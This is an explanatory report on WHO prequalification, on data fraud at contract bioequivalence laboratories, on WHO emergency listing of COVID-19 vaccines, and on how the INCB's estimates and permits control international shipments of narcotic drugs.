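The United States, which had been the WHO's largest contributor, left on 22 January 2026, a year after giving notice. Member states had already cut the WHO's budget for 2026 and 2027 to $4.2 billion, about a fifth less than its staff first proposed. Prequalification depends mostly on other donors. Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification* estimated the programme's budget at $30 million to $40 million a year, with about half from Unitaid, an agency that funds health products, and a fifth from the Gates Foundation. A fall in those donors' contributions would therefore threaten the programme more than the American exit itself does.

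Cuts to the buyers' budgets could do more damage. Donors pledged $11.34 billion to the Global Fund in November 2025, down from $15.7 billion in the previous round. Gavi sought $11.9 billion for 2026 to 2030 but had raised a little over $9 billion by June 2025, when the US health secretary announced that the US would stop contributing.

Suppose a listing costs a manufacturer $1 million in studies, factory improvements and fees, and the manufacturer earns 5 per cent on its sales. It needs $20 million in extra sales to recover the cost. If it expected $25 million in sales to donors and their budgets fall by 30 per cent, it would no longer recover that cost. Manufacturers of HIV medicines and childhood vaccines can spread the cost over large orders, so products with small markets would probably disappear first.

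Governments that take over purchases from donors could preserve the WHO's leverage by requiring medicines to be listed, as donors do. Many already use the list for their own purchases. But nothing obliges them to, and a government that wants to support a local factory can buy unlisted medicines from it. The United States can also keep buying FDA-approved medicines, whatever the WHO decides.

### How a generic passes or fails

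A generic manufacturer does not have to repeat the original clinical trials if it proves bioequivalence, meaning that the body absorbs the same amount of drug from the generic as from the original, at about the same speed. A contract laboratory typically gives healthy volunteers one product, waits until the drug has left their bodies, and then gives them the other. Half of the volunteers start with the generic. Staff take blood samples for hours after each dose and plot the drug's concentration over time. The area under that curve measures total exposure, and its highest point is the peak concentration.

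Statisticians then calculate the ratio of generic to original and a 90 per cent confidence interval, the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. The whole interval must lie between 80 and 125 per cent, normally for both exposure and peak. The limits are symmetrical in terms of ratios, since 1/0.80 = 1.25. In the simplest design the interval is

exp( ln *R* ± *t* × *s* × √(2/*n*) )

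where *R* is the average ratio, *n* is the number of volunteers, and *s* measures how much one person's exposure varies between doses of the same product. The factor *t* comes from statistical tables and is about 1.72 for 24 volunteers and 1.68 for 48. In these three studies the generic delivers on average 95 per cent as much drug as the original:

| Study | *s* | Volunteers | 90 per cent interval | Result |
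|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug with steady absorption | 0.20 | 24 | 86.0 to 104.9 per cent | Passes |
| Drug with variable absorption | 0.40 | 24 | 77.9 to 115.8 per cent | Fails |
| The same variable drug, larger study | 0.40 | 48 | 82.8 to 109.0 per cent | Passes |

The generic in the second study may be good, but 24 volunteers are too few to rule out an exposure below 80 per cent. A product can therefore fail because it is bad or because the manufacturer has not proved that it is good.

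A dishonest laboratory could make the failing study pass without recruiting more volunteers. For 12 of the 24 volunteers, it could replace the blood samples taken after the generic with more of the samples taken after the original. Those volunteers would then show a ratio of almost exactly 100 per cent, and the interval would shrink to roughly 85 to 112 per cent. The manufacturer pays the laboratory and wants a pass, so both have a motive to cheat. But the duplicated samples produce pairs of curves that match too closely, which inspectors can look for.

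### The removals of 2004

In May 2004, after an informal warning, WHO inspectors in India phoned WHO headquarters in Geneva to report serious deficiencies and suspected fraud in the bioequivalence studies behind Cipla's HIV medicines. On 27 May the WHO removed two of the products, lamivudine tablets and a combination of lamivudine and zidovudine, from its prequalification list. aidsmap's *WHO removes Cipla AZT, 3TC products from prequalification list* traced the problem to one contract laboratory in Bombay and noted that the removal became widely known only when the *New York Times* reported it.

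The WHO had waited for the inspectors' written confirmation before it published the findings. The delay also gave its Executive Board, which was meeting at the time, a chance to finish without an angry debate about generics. This helped protect the programme, but it kept buyers from learning immediately that the evidence was unreliable.

Further inspections led the WHO to remove three Ranbaxy products in August (a three-drug pill in two strengths and a two-drug tablet). At the time, few regulators routinely inspected bioequivalence laboratories. A European directive requesting such inspections had come into force only on 1 May, according to the WHO statement in Sudan Tribune's *Three aids medicines will be removed from prequalification list this week*.

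The WHO also wrote to all the manufacturers of listed HIV medicines, asking them to check their data. Ranbaxy withdrew its remaining antiretrovirals on 9 November, seven according to CBS News' *Lab Yanks HIV Drugs From U.N. List* and eight according to a later report. Ten days later Hetero, another Indian company, withdrew six, according to Clayden's *Generic ARVs and WHO prequalification list*. Aidsmap reported that the WHO spoke of "serious discrepancies" between the laboratories' original results and the results it had received. The WHO had no evidence that the medicines themselves were substandard.

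Patients could not safely stop taking the delisted drugs, because interrupted treatment can let HIV become resistant. The WHO advised them to switch to other listed products, or to continue with the delisted ones if they had no listed alternative. aidsmap's *WHO removes three Ranbaxy antiretrovirals from prequalification list* reported the WHO's assurance that inspectors had found no irregularities in the study of Cipla's three-drug pill, Triomune, so it could replace Ranbaxy's. Even so, national AIDS programmes struggled to find substitutes, and UNICEF refused a consignment that had already left the manufacturer.

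Many of the products returned fairly quickly. Cipla's two were back on the list before the end of 2004, according to aidsmap's *Two Cipla antiretrovirals return to WHO prequalification list*. Their quick return is hard to reconcile with 't Hoen and colleagues' claim that Cipla did not submit genuine bioequivalence studies. Ranbaxy hired other laboratories to repeat its tests and announced in 2005 that seven products were back on the list, according to aidsmap's *Ranbaxy says seven ARV products are back on WHO list*.

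Relisting did not prove that Ranbaxy had become trustworthy. In 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs and making false statements to the FDA, and agreed to pay $500 million.

### Contract laboratories under suspicion

A single contract laboratory may work for dozens of manufacturers, so false data found at one laboratory can cast doubt on hundreds of medicines. In May 2014 French inspectors examined nine trials at GVK Biosciences in Hyderabad. They found that employees had repeatedly passed off one person's electrocardiogram as another's, according to NovaMedica's *Another Indian firm draws WHO notice on testing, manufacturing concerns*. Electrocardiograms show whether volunteers are healthy and are not used to calculate bioequivalence, but if staff falsified them for years, regulators could not trust their other records. The European Union suspended more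 than 700 products in 2015. National authorities could delay a suspension if patients had no good alternative, and a manufacturer could have it lifted by submitting sound data from elsewhere.

WHO inspectors also found duplicated electrocardiograms at Quest Life Sciences in Chennai in October 2014, when they checked a study of a three-drug HIV tablet for the manufacturer Micro Labs. More than 67 per cent of the electrocardiograms were duplicates, according to Down To Earth's *WHO issues notice to Chennai lab*. Quest answered the findings in April 2015, and the WHO published a Notice of Concern that summer (Outsourcing-Pharma's *Duplicated ECGs and data issues land Indian CRO Quest with WHO warning* (2015)). The WHO uses such notices to tell buyers and other regulators about serious problems at a site, and can follow them by suspending products or recalling batches. Quest promised to repeat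 the whole study at its own expense (Business Standard's *Quest Life Sciences gets WHO notice* (2015)).

The falsification at Semler Research in Bangalore affected the blood measurements themselves. Semler advertised a January 2015 WHO visit as its fifth successful inspection, according to the Pink Sheet, a trade publication. That autumn, FDA inspectors found that someone had substituted and manipulated volunteers' samples. The WHO returned in December. Its inspectors compared concentration curves for particular pairs of volunteers and found signs of manipulation in at least five studies, as Pharma Focus Asia (2016) reported. The WHO concluded that several employees at different levels must have cooperated. Either the manipulation began after the earlier visits or four teams of inspectors had missed it.

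In an April 2016 notice, the WHO questioned 11 studies behind prequalified drugs and another 12 drugs under assessment, according to *EMA Reviewing Indian CRO Semler After FDA Warns of Data Integrity Issues* (Mezher, 2016). Semler's chief executive denied wrongdoing. The WHO asked the manufacturers, including Mylan and Lupin, for new bioequivalence studies or, where the rules allowed, biowaivers. A biowaiver lets a company rely on laboratory tests of how its tablet dissolves instead of a study in volunteers. Outsourcing-Pharma's *WHO says Semler Research manipulated data and warns repeat studies may needed* (2016) does not mention any drugs being immediately removed from the list. Asking for new evidence avoided a sudden shortage, but in the meantime patients depended on medicines whose evidence the WHO no longer trusted.

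At Synapse Labs in Pune, a European inspection found irregularities in study data and weaknesses in the computer systems that managed the data. Walder Wyss' *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* (2024) describes how the European Medicines Agency recommended suspending generics that Synapse had tested. The agency let national authorities postpone the suspension of critical medicines for up to two years, and manufacturers could restore their authorisations by submitting reliable studies.

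A laboratory can also resolve the WHO's concerns. The WHO issued a Notice of Concern to one unit of Accutest Research Laboratories in November 2022 and announced in August 2023 that the problems had been resolved.

### Reused tests and an empty building

In 2025 the WHO caught apparent manipulation at Meril Diagnostics, an Indian manufacturer of tests for HIV and malaria. The people assessing its new applications noticed possible problems in the data, and inspectors visited both of its sites in October. The WHO's *Notice of Concern* (2025) lists what they found:

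- Photographs on a camera's memory card showed the same test devices in records of different experiments.
- The dates stored in some photographs differed greatly from the claimed dates of the tests.
- Two employees had signed 39 study reports on a day when Meril could not show that either had entered the building.
- A certificate for blood specimens was three days older than the order for them, although the supplier had assembled the specimens to match that order.

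The problems affected four listed products as well as the new applications. The WHO published its notice on 19 December and delisted Meril's tests on 5 January 2026. The Global Fund (2025) advised everyone who was buying Meril products with its money, had an order pending or held stock.

The evidence about the tests themselves was mixed. The WHO (2026) reported that checks on 29 production lots found no failures. But Meril had not told the WHO about a complaint from Mozambique that one of its malaria tests had missed 38 infections. Clinics with no replacement could keep using the malaria tests if the benefits outweighed the risks. The WHO told health workers to treat even a faint line as positive, and to ask patients with a negative result to return if they did not improve.

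## How did the WHO decide which COVID-19 vaccines to list?

The WHO prequalifies only products that a national regulator has already licensed, and in a new epidemic there may be no licensed product. For COVID-19 vaccines it used the Emergency Use Listing, a temporary finding that a product's known benefits outweigh its known risks. From December 2020 it listed vaccines from American, European, Indian, Chinese and South Korean companies. It never reached a decision on Russia's Sputnik V.

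### A procedure from the Ebola epidemic

The WHO created the first version of the procedure during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016. According to the WHO's *Emergency Use Listing Procedure* (2022), manufacturers submitted two Ebola vaccines and the WHO listed neither. It listed 7 of 25 Ebola tests and 3 of 33 Zika tests, and many of the submissions for tests were poor. After a consultation in 2017, the WHO revised the procedure so that experts could do most of the work before an emergency began. In November 2020, it listed the first vaccine under the new rules, which was for polio.

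The procedure is meant mainly for emergencies that the WHO has declared to be of international concern. A company can apply if the disease is serious and existing products are inadequate. The company must already be running its remaining trials and must promise to apply for prequalification once a regulator licenses the product.

For a vaccine, the company submits evidence that its factory produces consistent batches and that the vaccine stays stable in storage. It also submits human data on the dose, safety and immune response. If the company has preliminary evidence that the vaccine prevents disease, it must include it. If not, the WHO can accept antibody levels as a substitute, provided that trials are under way to confirm the link between those levels and protection from disease. Companies can send their data in instalments, which Rodriguez (2021) calls a "rolling review".

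The WHO works with a regulator of record, the national authority responsible for overseeing the vaccine. How much it checks for itself depends on that regulator and on the company:

| | Company with prequalified vaccines | Company without any |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator the WHO considers strict has authorised the vaccine, and shares its reports | The WHO reviews the regulator's reports | Full review and WHO inspection |
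| No such authorisation or agreement | Shortened review of the company's own application | Full review and WHO inspection |

A group of outside experts evaluates the data and sends the company questions through WHO staff. A technical advisory group then weighs benefits against risks and recommends whether to list the vaccine. The WHO makes the final decision. During an emergency it aims to complete the initial review in a month, but the company can take much longer to answer the questions.

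A listing normally lasts 12 months, and the WHO can extend it. The company must monitor safety, finish its trials and promptly report changes to its manufacturing process. If a problem isn't solved, the WHO can restrict or withdraw the listing. A company that disagrees with a decision can complain to the responsible director and then to the WHO's Director-General, who makes the final decision. The WHO's legal immunity makes a lawsuit like the one against the Seabed Authority very unlikely.

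### Ten vaccines and their dates

Most vaccines have no single application date because companies sent data in instalments. Russia first sought a listing for Sputnik V in February 2021, according to Pharmaceutical Technology, and FactChecker's *Explained* dates the start of Covaxin's process to April. The table therefore counts days from authorisation by a regulator of record, not from application. The listing dates and later changes come from a status table that the WHO (2023) published that August.

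| Vaccine | National or EU authorisation | WHO listing | Days between | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | EU, 21 December 2020 | 31 December 2020 | 10 | Extended to children from 5 in 2022 |
| AstraZeneca, made by the Serum Institute of India | India, 3 January 2021 | 15 February 2021 | 43 | Booster added in 2022 |
| Janssen | EU, 11 March 2021 | 12 March 2021 | 1 | Booster added in 2022 |
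| Moderna | EU, 6 January 2021 | 30 April 2021 | 114 | Extended to children from 6 in 2022 |
| Sinopharm (Beijing) | China, 31 December 2020 | 7 May 2021 | 127 | Extended to people of 60 and over in 2022 |
| Sinovac | China, 6 February 2021 | 1 June 2021 | 115 | Extended to children from 3 in 2022 |
| Covaxin | India, 3 January 2021 | 3 November 2021 | 304 | Supply to UN agencies suspended in 2022 |
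| Novavax, European version | EU, 20 December 2021 | 20 December 2021 | 0 | Extended to ages 12 to 17 in 2022 |
| CanSino | China, 25 February 2021 | 19 May 2022 | 448 | Booster added in 2023 |
| Sputnik V | Russia, 11 August 2020 | None | – | Undecided in August 2023 |

### Sinopharm and Sinovac: listed despite gaps

Sinopharm's main trial took place in the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Egypt and Jordan. Researchers calculated the vaccine's efficacy by comparing the risk of falling ill in two groups:

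efficacy = 1 − (risk with the vaccine ÷ risk with a placebo)

WHO's *Evidence Assessment* (2021) reports on a trial with 13,765 people in each group. COVID-19 developed in 21 people who received the vaccine and 95 who received the placebo, which gives an efficacy of 1 − 21/95, or about 78 per cent. But only 209 people in the vaccine group and 206 in the placebo group were 60 or older. None of them fell ill, so the trial could not measure efficacy in the people most likely to die of COVID-19. It also had too few severe cases to show how well the vaccine prevented them.

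A study in Bahrain estimated that the vaccine was 91 per cent effective in people over 60. This evidence was weaker because people who chose to be vaccinated may also have avoided infection in other ways. Advisers to the WHO had high confidence in the vaccine's efficacy at ages 18 to 59 but low confidence in its efficacy for older people. They had very low confidence that serious side effects were rare in older people. Jin Dong-yan, a Hong Kong scientist, told the South China Morning Post that the problem was missing data, not evidence of harm.

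UN News' *WHO approves Chinese COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use* reported that the WHO still did not recommend an upper age limit, because the data suggested that older people would probably benefit. That was a reasonable risk to take during a pandemic, when other vaccines were scarce. A formal extension to older people followed 18 months later, after the WHO's advisers received more data on this age group.

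Sinovac's vaccine had very different results in three large trials. Its efficacy was about 51 per cent in Brazil, 65 per cent in Indonesia and 84 per cent in Turkey, according to WHO's *Recommendation for an Emergency Use Listing of COVID-19 Vaccine (Vero Cell), Inactivated* (2021). The WHO wanted at least about 50 per cent, so the Brazilian result only just passed. That trial had recruited health workers, who were heavily exposed to the virus. Earlier studies had found a stronger antibody response with four weeks between doses, but Sinovac chose two weeks for the main trials to protect people sooner.

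Inspectors from the WHO and South Africa visited Sinovac's Beijing factory in February 2021, with Chinese officials as observers. Sinovac resolved most of the problems the inspectors raised, and the WHO listed the vaccine on 1 June.

### Covaxin: listed, then suspended

Bharat Biotech, an Indian company, developed Covaxin. The WHO started its review in July 2021 and repeatedly asked for more information. The advisory group met on 26 October but wanted further clarifications before making a final assessment. It met again on 3 November, and the WHO listed the vaccine that day. Covaxin's trial had found an efficacy of 78 per cent.

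The WHO did not inspect Covaxin's production on site until March 2022, according to The Wire's *In WHO Statement, a Clue to Why It Suspended Covaxin Supply* (2022). The WHO's listing procedure allows a shortened review for companies that have prequalified vaccines, and Covaxin's maker, Bharat Biotech, had some. On 2 April, after the inspection, the WHO announced that supply through UN agencies had been suspended. WHO's *Suspension of supply of COVID-19 vaccine (COVAXIN®)* (2022) cited deficiencies in manufacturing practice and advised countries that used the vaccine to "take action as appropriate".

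The WHO told The Wire that Bharat Biotech had changed its manufacturing process after the listing without submitting the changes for review. It refused to give details, citing confidentiality. It also said the vaccine was effective and had no safety concerns. Neeta Sanghi, a supply-chain expert, found the suspension illogical if that was true. But inspectors do not need proof of a bad batch to act, because once a company changes its process without review, regulators no longer know whether new batches match the vaccine tested in the trials. The WHO could have avoided much of the confusion by explaining this publicly.

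Bharat Biotech promised to correct the deficiencies. A day before the supply suspension, it had announced that it was slowing production because demand was falling and its factories needed upgrades. The suspension was still in force in August 2023.

### Sputnik V: no decision

WHO inspectors visited nine Russian sites that had helped to develop or make Sputnik V, mostly together with the European Medicines Agency, as The Moscow Times' *WHO Finds Production Infringements at Sputnik V Manufacturer* (2021) reported. They raised serious concerns about one, a plant in Ufa run by the company Pharmstandard. WHO's *Summary Report of Preliminary Inspection Findings* (2021) lists six, including doubts about:

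- the integrity of test results;
- the tracing of batches;
- measures against cross-contamination;
- the filtration that was supposed to keep the vaccine sterile.

The plant replied that it only filled vials, that it had already fixed the problems, and that the inspectors had not questioned the vaccine's safety or efficacy. However, contamination during filling can harm patients even if the vaccine itself is safe and effective. The findings applied only to the Ufa plant, but in September an official at the WHO's Americas office cited them as the reason for suspending the whole listing process (The Moscow Times).

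A legal requirement also delayed the assessment of Russia's Sputnik V vaccine, because every applicant must sign a letter giving the WHO full control over the assessment and the publication of its results. In October 2021 the Russian health minister said that only paperwork remained. The WHO's Mariângela Simão replied that data were also missing, according to Reuters (2021). On 21 October she said the process was restarting after a delay over the applicant's agreement to the rules, as reported in TASS's *WHO expects to receive additional data on Russia's Sputnik V vaccine*.

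Inspectors were due to return on 7 March 2022, but Russia invaded Ukraine in February. According to the Daily Herald, Simão said it had become difficult to book flights and use credit cards. The WHO postponed the visit and had still made no decision when the COVID-19 emergency ended in May 2023.

### What a listing opened

Many governments authorised vaccines that the WHO had not listed. Forty-five countries and territories had authorised Sinopharm's vaccine before the WHO listed it, and more than 60 countries approved Sputnik V without a listing. Sinovac had distributed 260 million doses before the WHO listed its vaccine.

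But COVAX, the international scheme that bought vaccines mainly for poorer countries, would supply only listed vaccines. In July 2021, soon after the WHO listed the Sinopharm and Sinovac vaccines, Gavi agreed to buy 110 million doses of them for COVAX, with options for more. A listing also helped governments approve a vaccine quickly if their own regulators could not assess all the data, according to a WHO announcement on ReliefWeb.

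Governments then used the list at their borders. From 8 November 2021 the United States generally required foreign air travellers to have had a vaccine that either the FDA or the WHO had approved or listed. The WHO had listed Covaxin five days earlier. People who had received only Sputnik V, which the WHO was still reviewing, did not qualify, although they had no say in the review. Britain recognised the listed Chinese and Indian vaccines later that month.

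### Was the WHO biased?

At the G20 summit on 30 October 2021, President Putin blamed protectionism and unfair competition for unequal access to vaccines, and complained that countries did not recognise each other's vaccines. Prime Minister Modi urged the WHO at the same summit to approve Indian vaccines quickly. The WHO listed India's Covaxin four days later, so one could equally suspect it of giving in to India. One could also suspect it of leniency towards China, because Sinopharm had published very little data beyond its efficacy figures, as Al Jazeera's *WHO approves emergency use of China’s Sinopharm COVID vaccine* noted.

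The review times do not show a simple preference for Western companies. Moderna waited 114 days for WHO listing after European authorisation, almost as long as Sinovac waited after Chinese authorisation. The WHO had also not decided on some European vaccines by the end of the emergency. Sanofi had been sending data since July 2021, before Sputnik V's process restarted.

The European Medicines Agency never authorised Sputnik V either. South Africa, which has friendly relations with Russia, declined to authorise it in October 2021, according to Collins, in *Sputnik V vaccine not approved in South Africa*. Its regulator wanted evidence that the vaccine was safe where HIV was common, because earlier trials of HIV vaccines built on a similar virus had raised concerns. This objection differed from the WHO's, so it does not confirm the findings at Ufa, but South Africa's refusal makes a purely Western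 campaign against the vaccine less plausible.

The WHO's disclosures are better evidence of uneven treatment. It published the Ufa plant's deficiencies while still reviewing the vaccine, but refused to describe those at Bharat Biotech. It also inspected Sinovac's factory before listing its vaccine but Bharat Biotech's only afterwards, although both companies already had a prequalified vaccine. The WHO may therefore have treated India more gently than Russia or China, though pandemic travel restrictions could explain the late inspection.

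The procedure also favors companies whose regulators the WHO considers strict, and most of those regulators are in rich countries. Relying on their reviews saves months of duplicated work, but a company from elsewhere has to prove more to the WHO directly, even if its vaccine is equally good.

This evidence cannot rule out political influence. The day counts start from national authorisation rather than from a complete application, and they include time that companies spent answering questions. Russia authorised Sputnik V before its large efficacy trial had begun, so counting from that date would make the WHO look slower than it was. A fair test would need the dates of every question and answer, which the WHO and the companies keep confidential.

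The WHO held up at least one Western application for openly political reasons. In March 2022 it put a vaccine from the Canadian company Medicago on hold because the tobacco company Philip Morris owned part of the business. Medicago later withdrew its application.

### Listings since the pandemic

The WHO no longer accepts new COVID-19 vaccine applications or resubmissions under the emergency procedure, according to WHO's *Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)*. New vaccines must go through ordinary prequalification. The Spanish company Hipra obtained prequalification for its COVID-19 vaccine in October 2023, according to a WHO (2024) summary. The polio vaccine listed in 2020 moved from emergency listing to prequalification, as intended, in December 2023.

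For mpox, the WHO used both emergency listing and prequalification. It invited manufacturers to apply for emergency listing in August 2024, days before it declared an international emergency. But the main vaccine, made by Bavarian Nordic, already had a European licence, and the WHO prequalified it on 13 September. It gave an emergency listing to a Japanese vaccine, LC16m8, on 19 November, after Japan had promised about three million doses to the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It also listed several mpox tests, starting in October. The mpox emergency ended in September 2025.

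The WHO has not replaced the rules since the pandemic. In June 2026, its website still carried the *Emergency use listing procedure* dated 9 August 2022.

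## How are international shipments of narcotic medicines authorised?

A shipment of morphine needs permits from the governments of both the importing and exporting countries. The quantity must also fit within the importing country's yearly estimate, which the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) confirms. If a government files no estimate, INCB sets one. According to INCB's *Narcotic Drugs 2024*, these controls cover 136 drugs, including morphine, codeine, heroin, methadone, cannabis and coca leaf.

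### From permits to yearly limits

In 1912 governments agreed at The Hague that only medical and scientific needs justified making morphine, heroin or cocaine. Each government decided for itself how much it needed, and no international body checked. Factories in western and central Europe kept exporting far more than doctors could use. Renborg (1964), a former League of Nations official, recalls that League staff found from trade statistics that at least 100 tonnes had gone to unknown destinations between 1925 and 1929. Steinig (1968), in *The international system of narcotics control*, puts the world's lawful needs in those years at about 39 tonnes a year, so the untraced amount was at least half as large as the lawful market.

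A 1925 convention introduced matching import certificates and export authorisations. It also created a board of independent experts to collect trade statistics. Officials could then trace shipments, but countries could still order any amount.

Governments met again in 1931 to limit manufacture. They considered a draft that divided world production by quota among the existing manufacturing countries. Most delegates rejected it because it would have given those countries a virtual monopoly. Gaston Bourgois of France and the Japanese delegation wrote a replacement almost overnight. Under their scheme, each government estimated its own needs, and the sum of the estimates limited world production.

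The Single Convention of 1961 replaced most of the earlier treaties and merged their two supervisory bodies into the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which began work in 1968. The UN's Economic and Social Council elects the board's members for five years. Three must have medical or pharmaceutical experience and come from a list that the WHO draws up.

### Why states let a committee set their estimates

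The 1931 convention required a supervisory body to write an estimate for any country that failed to file one, whether or not it was a party. If estimates had covered only parties, a factory could have sold unlimited morphine to a country outside the treaty, and smugglers could have carried it back. The INCB now has the duty to write missing estimates.

This power is less intrusive than it looks, because the estimates placed no new duties on countries outside the treaty. According to the League's own commentary, which Renborg quotes, they bound only the parties, including in their trade with non-parties. Steinig describes them more broadly, as binding on every government in the world. Parties had to stop selling to a non-party once its estimate was used up, but its government could submit a revised estimate if it disagreed with the figure.

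Governments also kept most of the control over their own figures. The Board can ask how a government calculated its estimate, but needs the government's consent to change it. It may not question the amounts that governments hold in reserve for "special purposes", such as supplying their armed forces. If the Board and a government cannot agree on an estimate, the Board may publish its own. It uses this power routinely. INCB (2025) reports that in 2024 the Board approved over 3,800 estimates and established 380 itself, for more than 1,500 tonnes of drugs.

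Steinig credits public outrage over the drug leaks of the 1920s with pushing governments to accept these controls. In 1932 the League's Council asked for a study of whether the same controls could work for arms, much as people now ask whether quantity caps could work for AI chips.

### How one order of morphine crosses a border

Suppose that a wholesaler in a country that makes no morphine wants to buy 20 kg from a British factory. Its government has already estimated how much morphine the country will consume, how much its manufacturers will turn into other drugs, and how much it wants in stock at the end of the year. The Board has confirmed and published the estimate, which gives it legal force, according to INCB's *Narcotic Drugs* (2024). The order then goes through five steps, which the amended convention published by the United Nations (1975) sets out:

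1. **Import certificate.** The wholesaler's government approves the purchase. Its permit names the drug, the quantity, the two companies and the period in which the shipment must take place.
2. **Export authorisation.** The British factory shows the certificate to the British government, which must not knowingly let exports exceed the other country's estimate. The British permit quotes the certificate's number and date.
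3. **Customs.** A copy of the export authorisation travels with the morphine, and another goes to the importing government. Customs officers must detain a consignment that has no copy, and countries along the route must ask to see one too.
4. **Confirmation.** The importing government writes the amount it received on the authorisation and returns it. If 20 kg left Britain and 18 kg arrived, British officials can see the difference.
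5. **Statistics.** Both governments report their imports and exports to the Board within a month of the end of each quarter. By 30 June of the following year they also report what they manufactured, consumed, seized and held in stock.

The Board can then compare Britain's exports with the other country's imports. A mismatch might come from a clerical error, a shipment that was at sea when the quarter ended, or a theft. The Board also asks about figures that look odd. *Legal trade in narcotics in 1952*, for example, describes a government that reported making 18 kg of morphine from 26 kg of codeine, a conversion nobody had reported before. The government explained that it had only recovered the morphine from the waste left by codeine production.

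Governments can now exchange both permits through an online system called I2ES, which replaces the paper documents, according to UN Ukraine.

### The supply limit in kilograms

For each drug, the convention limits the total that a country may manufacture and import in a year:

*M* + *I* ≤ *C* + *U* + *X* + *S* + *G* − *R*

*M* is the quantity manufactured and *I* the quantity imported. On the other side, *C* is the quantity consumed, *U* the quantity used to make other drugs, *X* the quantity exported, *S* the quantity needed to bring stocks up to the planned level, and *G* the quantity the government buys for its special reserve. *R* covers seized drugs released for lawful use and drugs taken from the special reserve for civilians. *C*, *U*, *S* and *G* count only up to the level in the estimate. The convention treats a drug as consumed when a pharmacy, hospital or laboratory receives it,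 so the formula does not show what happens to it afterwards.

An exporting government uses the total of the importing country's estimates, which the Board publishes in advance, because it cannot wait for the final figures. Suppose the importing country expects to consume 60 kg of morphine and turn 10 kg into other drugs. It has 15 kg in stock, wants to raise that to 25 kg by December, and plans no special reserve. Its total is 60 + 10 + (25 − 15) = 80 kg.

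| Month | What happens | Total of estimates | Imported so far | Still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | The year begins | 80 kg | 0 kg | 80 kg |
| April | A shipment of 50 kg arrives | 80 kg | 50 kg | 30 kg |
| July | The 20 kg from Britain arrives | 80 kg | 70 kg | 10 kg |
| August | The Board confirms a supplementary estimate of 15 kg for a new cancer hospital | 95 kg | 70 kg | 25 kg |
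| September | A shipment of 20 kg arrives | 95 kg | 90 kg | 5 kg |
| November | A wholesaler orders 12 kg | 95 kg | 90 kg | 5 kg |

Without the supplementary estimate, the September shipment would have been too large. The exporting government must stop the November order, because it would bring imports to 102 kg, 7 kg above the limit. The wholesaler can reduce the order to 5 kg, or its government can file another supplementary estimate and explain why the country needs more.

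An exporter that does not know about a shipment from elsewhere might send the 12 kg anyway. When the Board sees the excess in the quarterly statistics, it can notify other exporting countries, which must then authorise no more morphine exports to the importing country until the next year. They may make an exception if the importing country files a supplementary estimate covering both the excess and the new order, or if the exporting government considers a shipment essential for treating the sick.

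The Board also deducts excess imports still in stock from the country's total for the following year. If the country consumed 75 kg, converted 10 kg and was entitled to add 10 kg to its stocks, its limit was 95 kg. If it imported 102 kg, the Board would deduct the extra 7 kg. INCB (1987) lists both supplementary estimates and these deductions among the reasons for updating the Board's figures for 1985.

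Opium has a further control that comes closer to a licence. A country that did not export opium in the decade before 1961 must get the approval of the Economic and Social Council before it produces more than five tonnes a year for export. Other parties may not buy that opium without the approval. Countries that were already exporting kept their right to continue, which protected them from new competitors.

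### Questions, publicity and embargoes

The Board cannot fine a government, and it needs the government's consent to send inspectors. If it believes that a country is seriously endangering the aims of the convention, it first asks the government confidentially to explain. It can then call for specific remedies or propose a study inside the country. If these steps fail, it can report the case to all the parties and to the Economic and Social Council. If nine of its thirteen members agree, it can also recommend that the parties stop importing drugs from the country, exporting drugs to it, or both.

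Unlike the export stop in the morphine example, which the parties must obey, this embargo is only recommended. In 1934 the League's Assembly reported that governments had applied the export stop several times in the past year. The recommended embargo had never been used by January 2023, according to *The Spectre of Article 14* (2023), an analysis by the drug policy research groups IDPC and GDPO. Officials began the procedure three times before the Second World War, and the INCB had threatened action about five times by 2012. Herbert Schaepe, the Board's secretary from 1991 to 2004, said governments gave way because they did not want the Board to name them. Because the early stages are confidential, it is hard for outsiders to check how much those governments changed.

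Some delegates wanted the 1961 convention to include a mandatory embargo, and the United States proposed one again in 1972. The Soviet Union and others refused both times because they did not want a committee of experts to override national governments. An import embargo can also deprive patients of painkillers, yet it barely affects a country that makes its own. The drafters of the 1961 convention therefore added the option of an export embargo, which reduces an offending country's income.

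The only case that has become public is Afghanistan's, which the Board opened in 2000 over illicit opium production. An embargo would have blocked lawful medicines without affecting smuggling. In May 2018, with the Afghan government's consent, the Board instead invoked a provision that lets it ask UN agencies for technical and financial help for the country, according to the UN Information Service.

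Richer countries have also challenged the Board's authority. At the 1961 conference, Canada's delegate said his country had no reason to fear that the enforcement provisions would be applied to it. In 2018 the Board accused Canada of violating fundamental provisions of the convention by legalising cannabis for recreational use, but Canada went ahead. IDPC and GDPO think the Board may have opened confidential proceedings against some of the governments that have legalised recreational cannabis.

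### Why the illegal trade survived

The permits and estimates reduced leaks from lawful trade. In 1933 the American representative told the League's drug committee that sources of supply in western Europe were rapidly drying up. Steinig writes that by 1936 traffickers could no longer get drugs from licensed factories, apart from tiny amounts on forged prescriptions. Steinig worked for the system he was describing, but the traffickers' behaviour supports his account. They began to build secret factories, which they had little reason to do while they could buy from lawful ones.

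More recent evidence is more limited. Over five years, the INCB helped governments check suspicious permits and transactions in 73 cases. Those cases involved psychotropic substances, which include many sedatives and are covered by a separate treaty. A check does not mean that anyone had diverted the drugs.

The system depends on licensed companies and on governments that keep accounts, so it misses illicit producers such as heroin laboratories, which operate without licences and don't report what they make. In 2005 the Board's president said that virtually all the heroin abused in Europe came from Afghanistan (UN Information Service, 2005). An estimated 331 million people used drugs in 2024 (UN News, *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread*, 2026). That figure includes drugs outside the Single Convention, but it gives an idea of how large the illegal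 market still is.

Synthetic drugs are even harder to control because making them doesn't require poppy fields. A 1988 convention therefore extended controls to precursors, the chemicals used to make drugs. Exporting governments can use a system called PEN Online to warn importing governments before a precursor leaves. In March 2025, officials used it to stop three tonnes of a chemical that could have made between 1.4 and 3.3 tonnes of fentanyl, an extremely strong opioid. Mishra (2026), in *UN drug alert stops shipment*, equates this to up to 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses of about two milligrams each.

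Governments acted quickly, only three months after the chemical came under international control. But many precursors also have ordinary industrial uses, and INCB (2026) acknowledges that criminal groups exploit gaps in the rules.

### Countries short of pain relief

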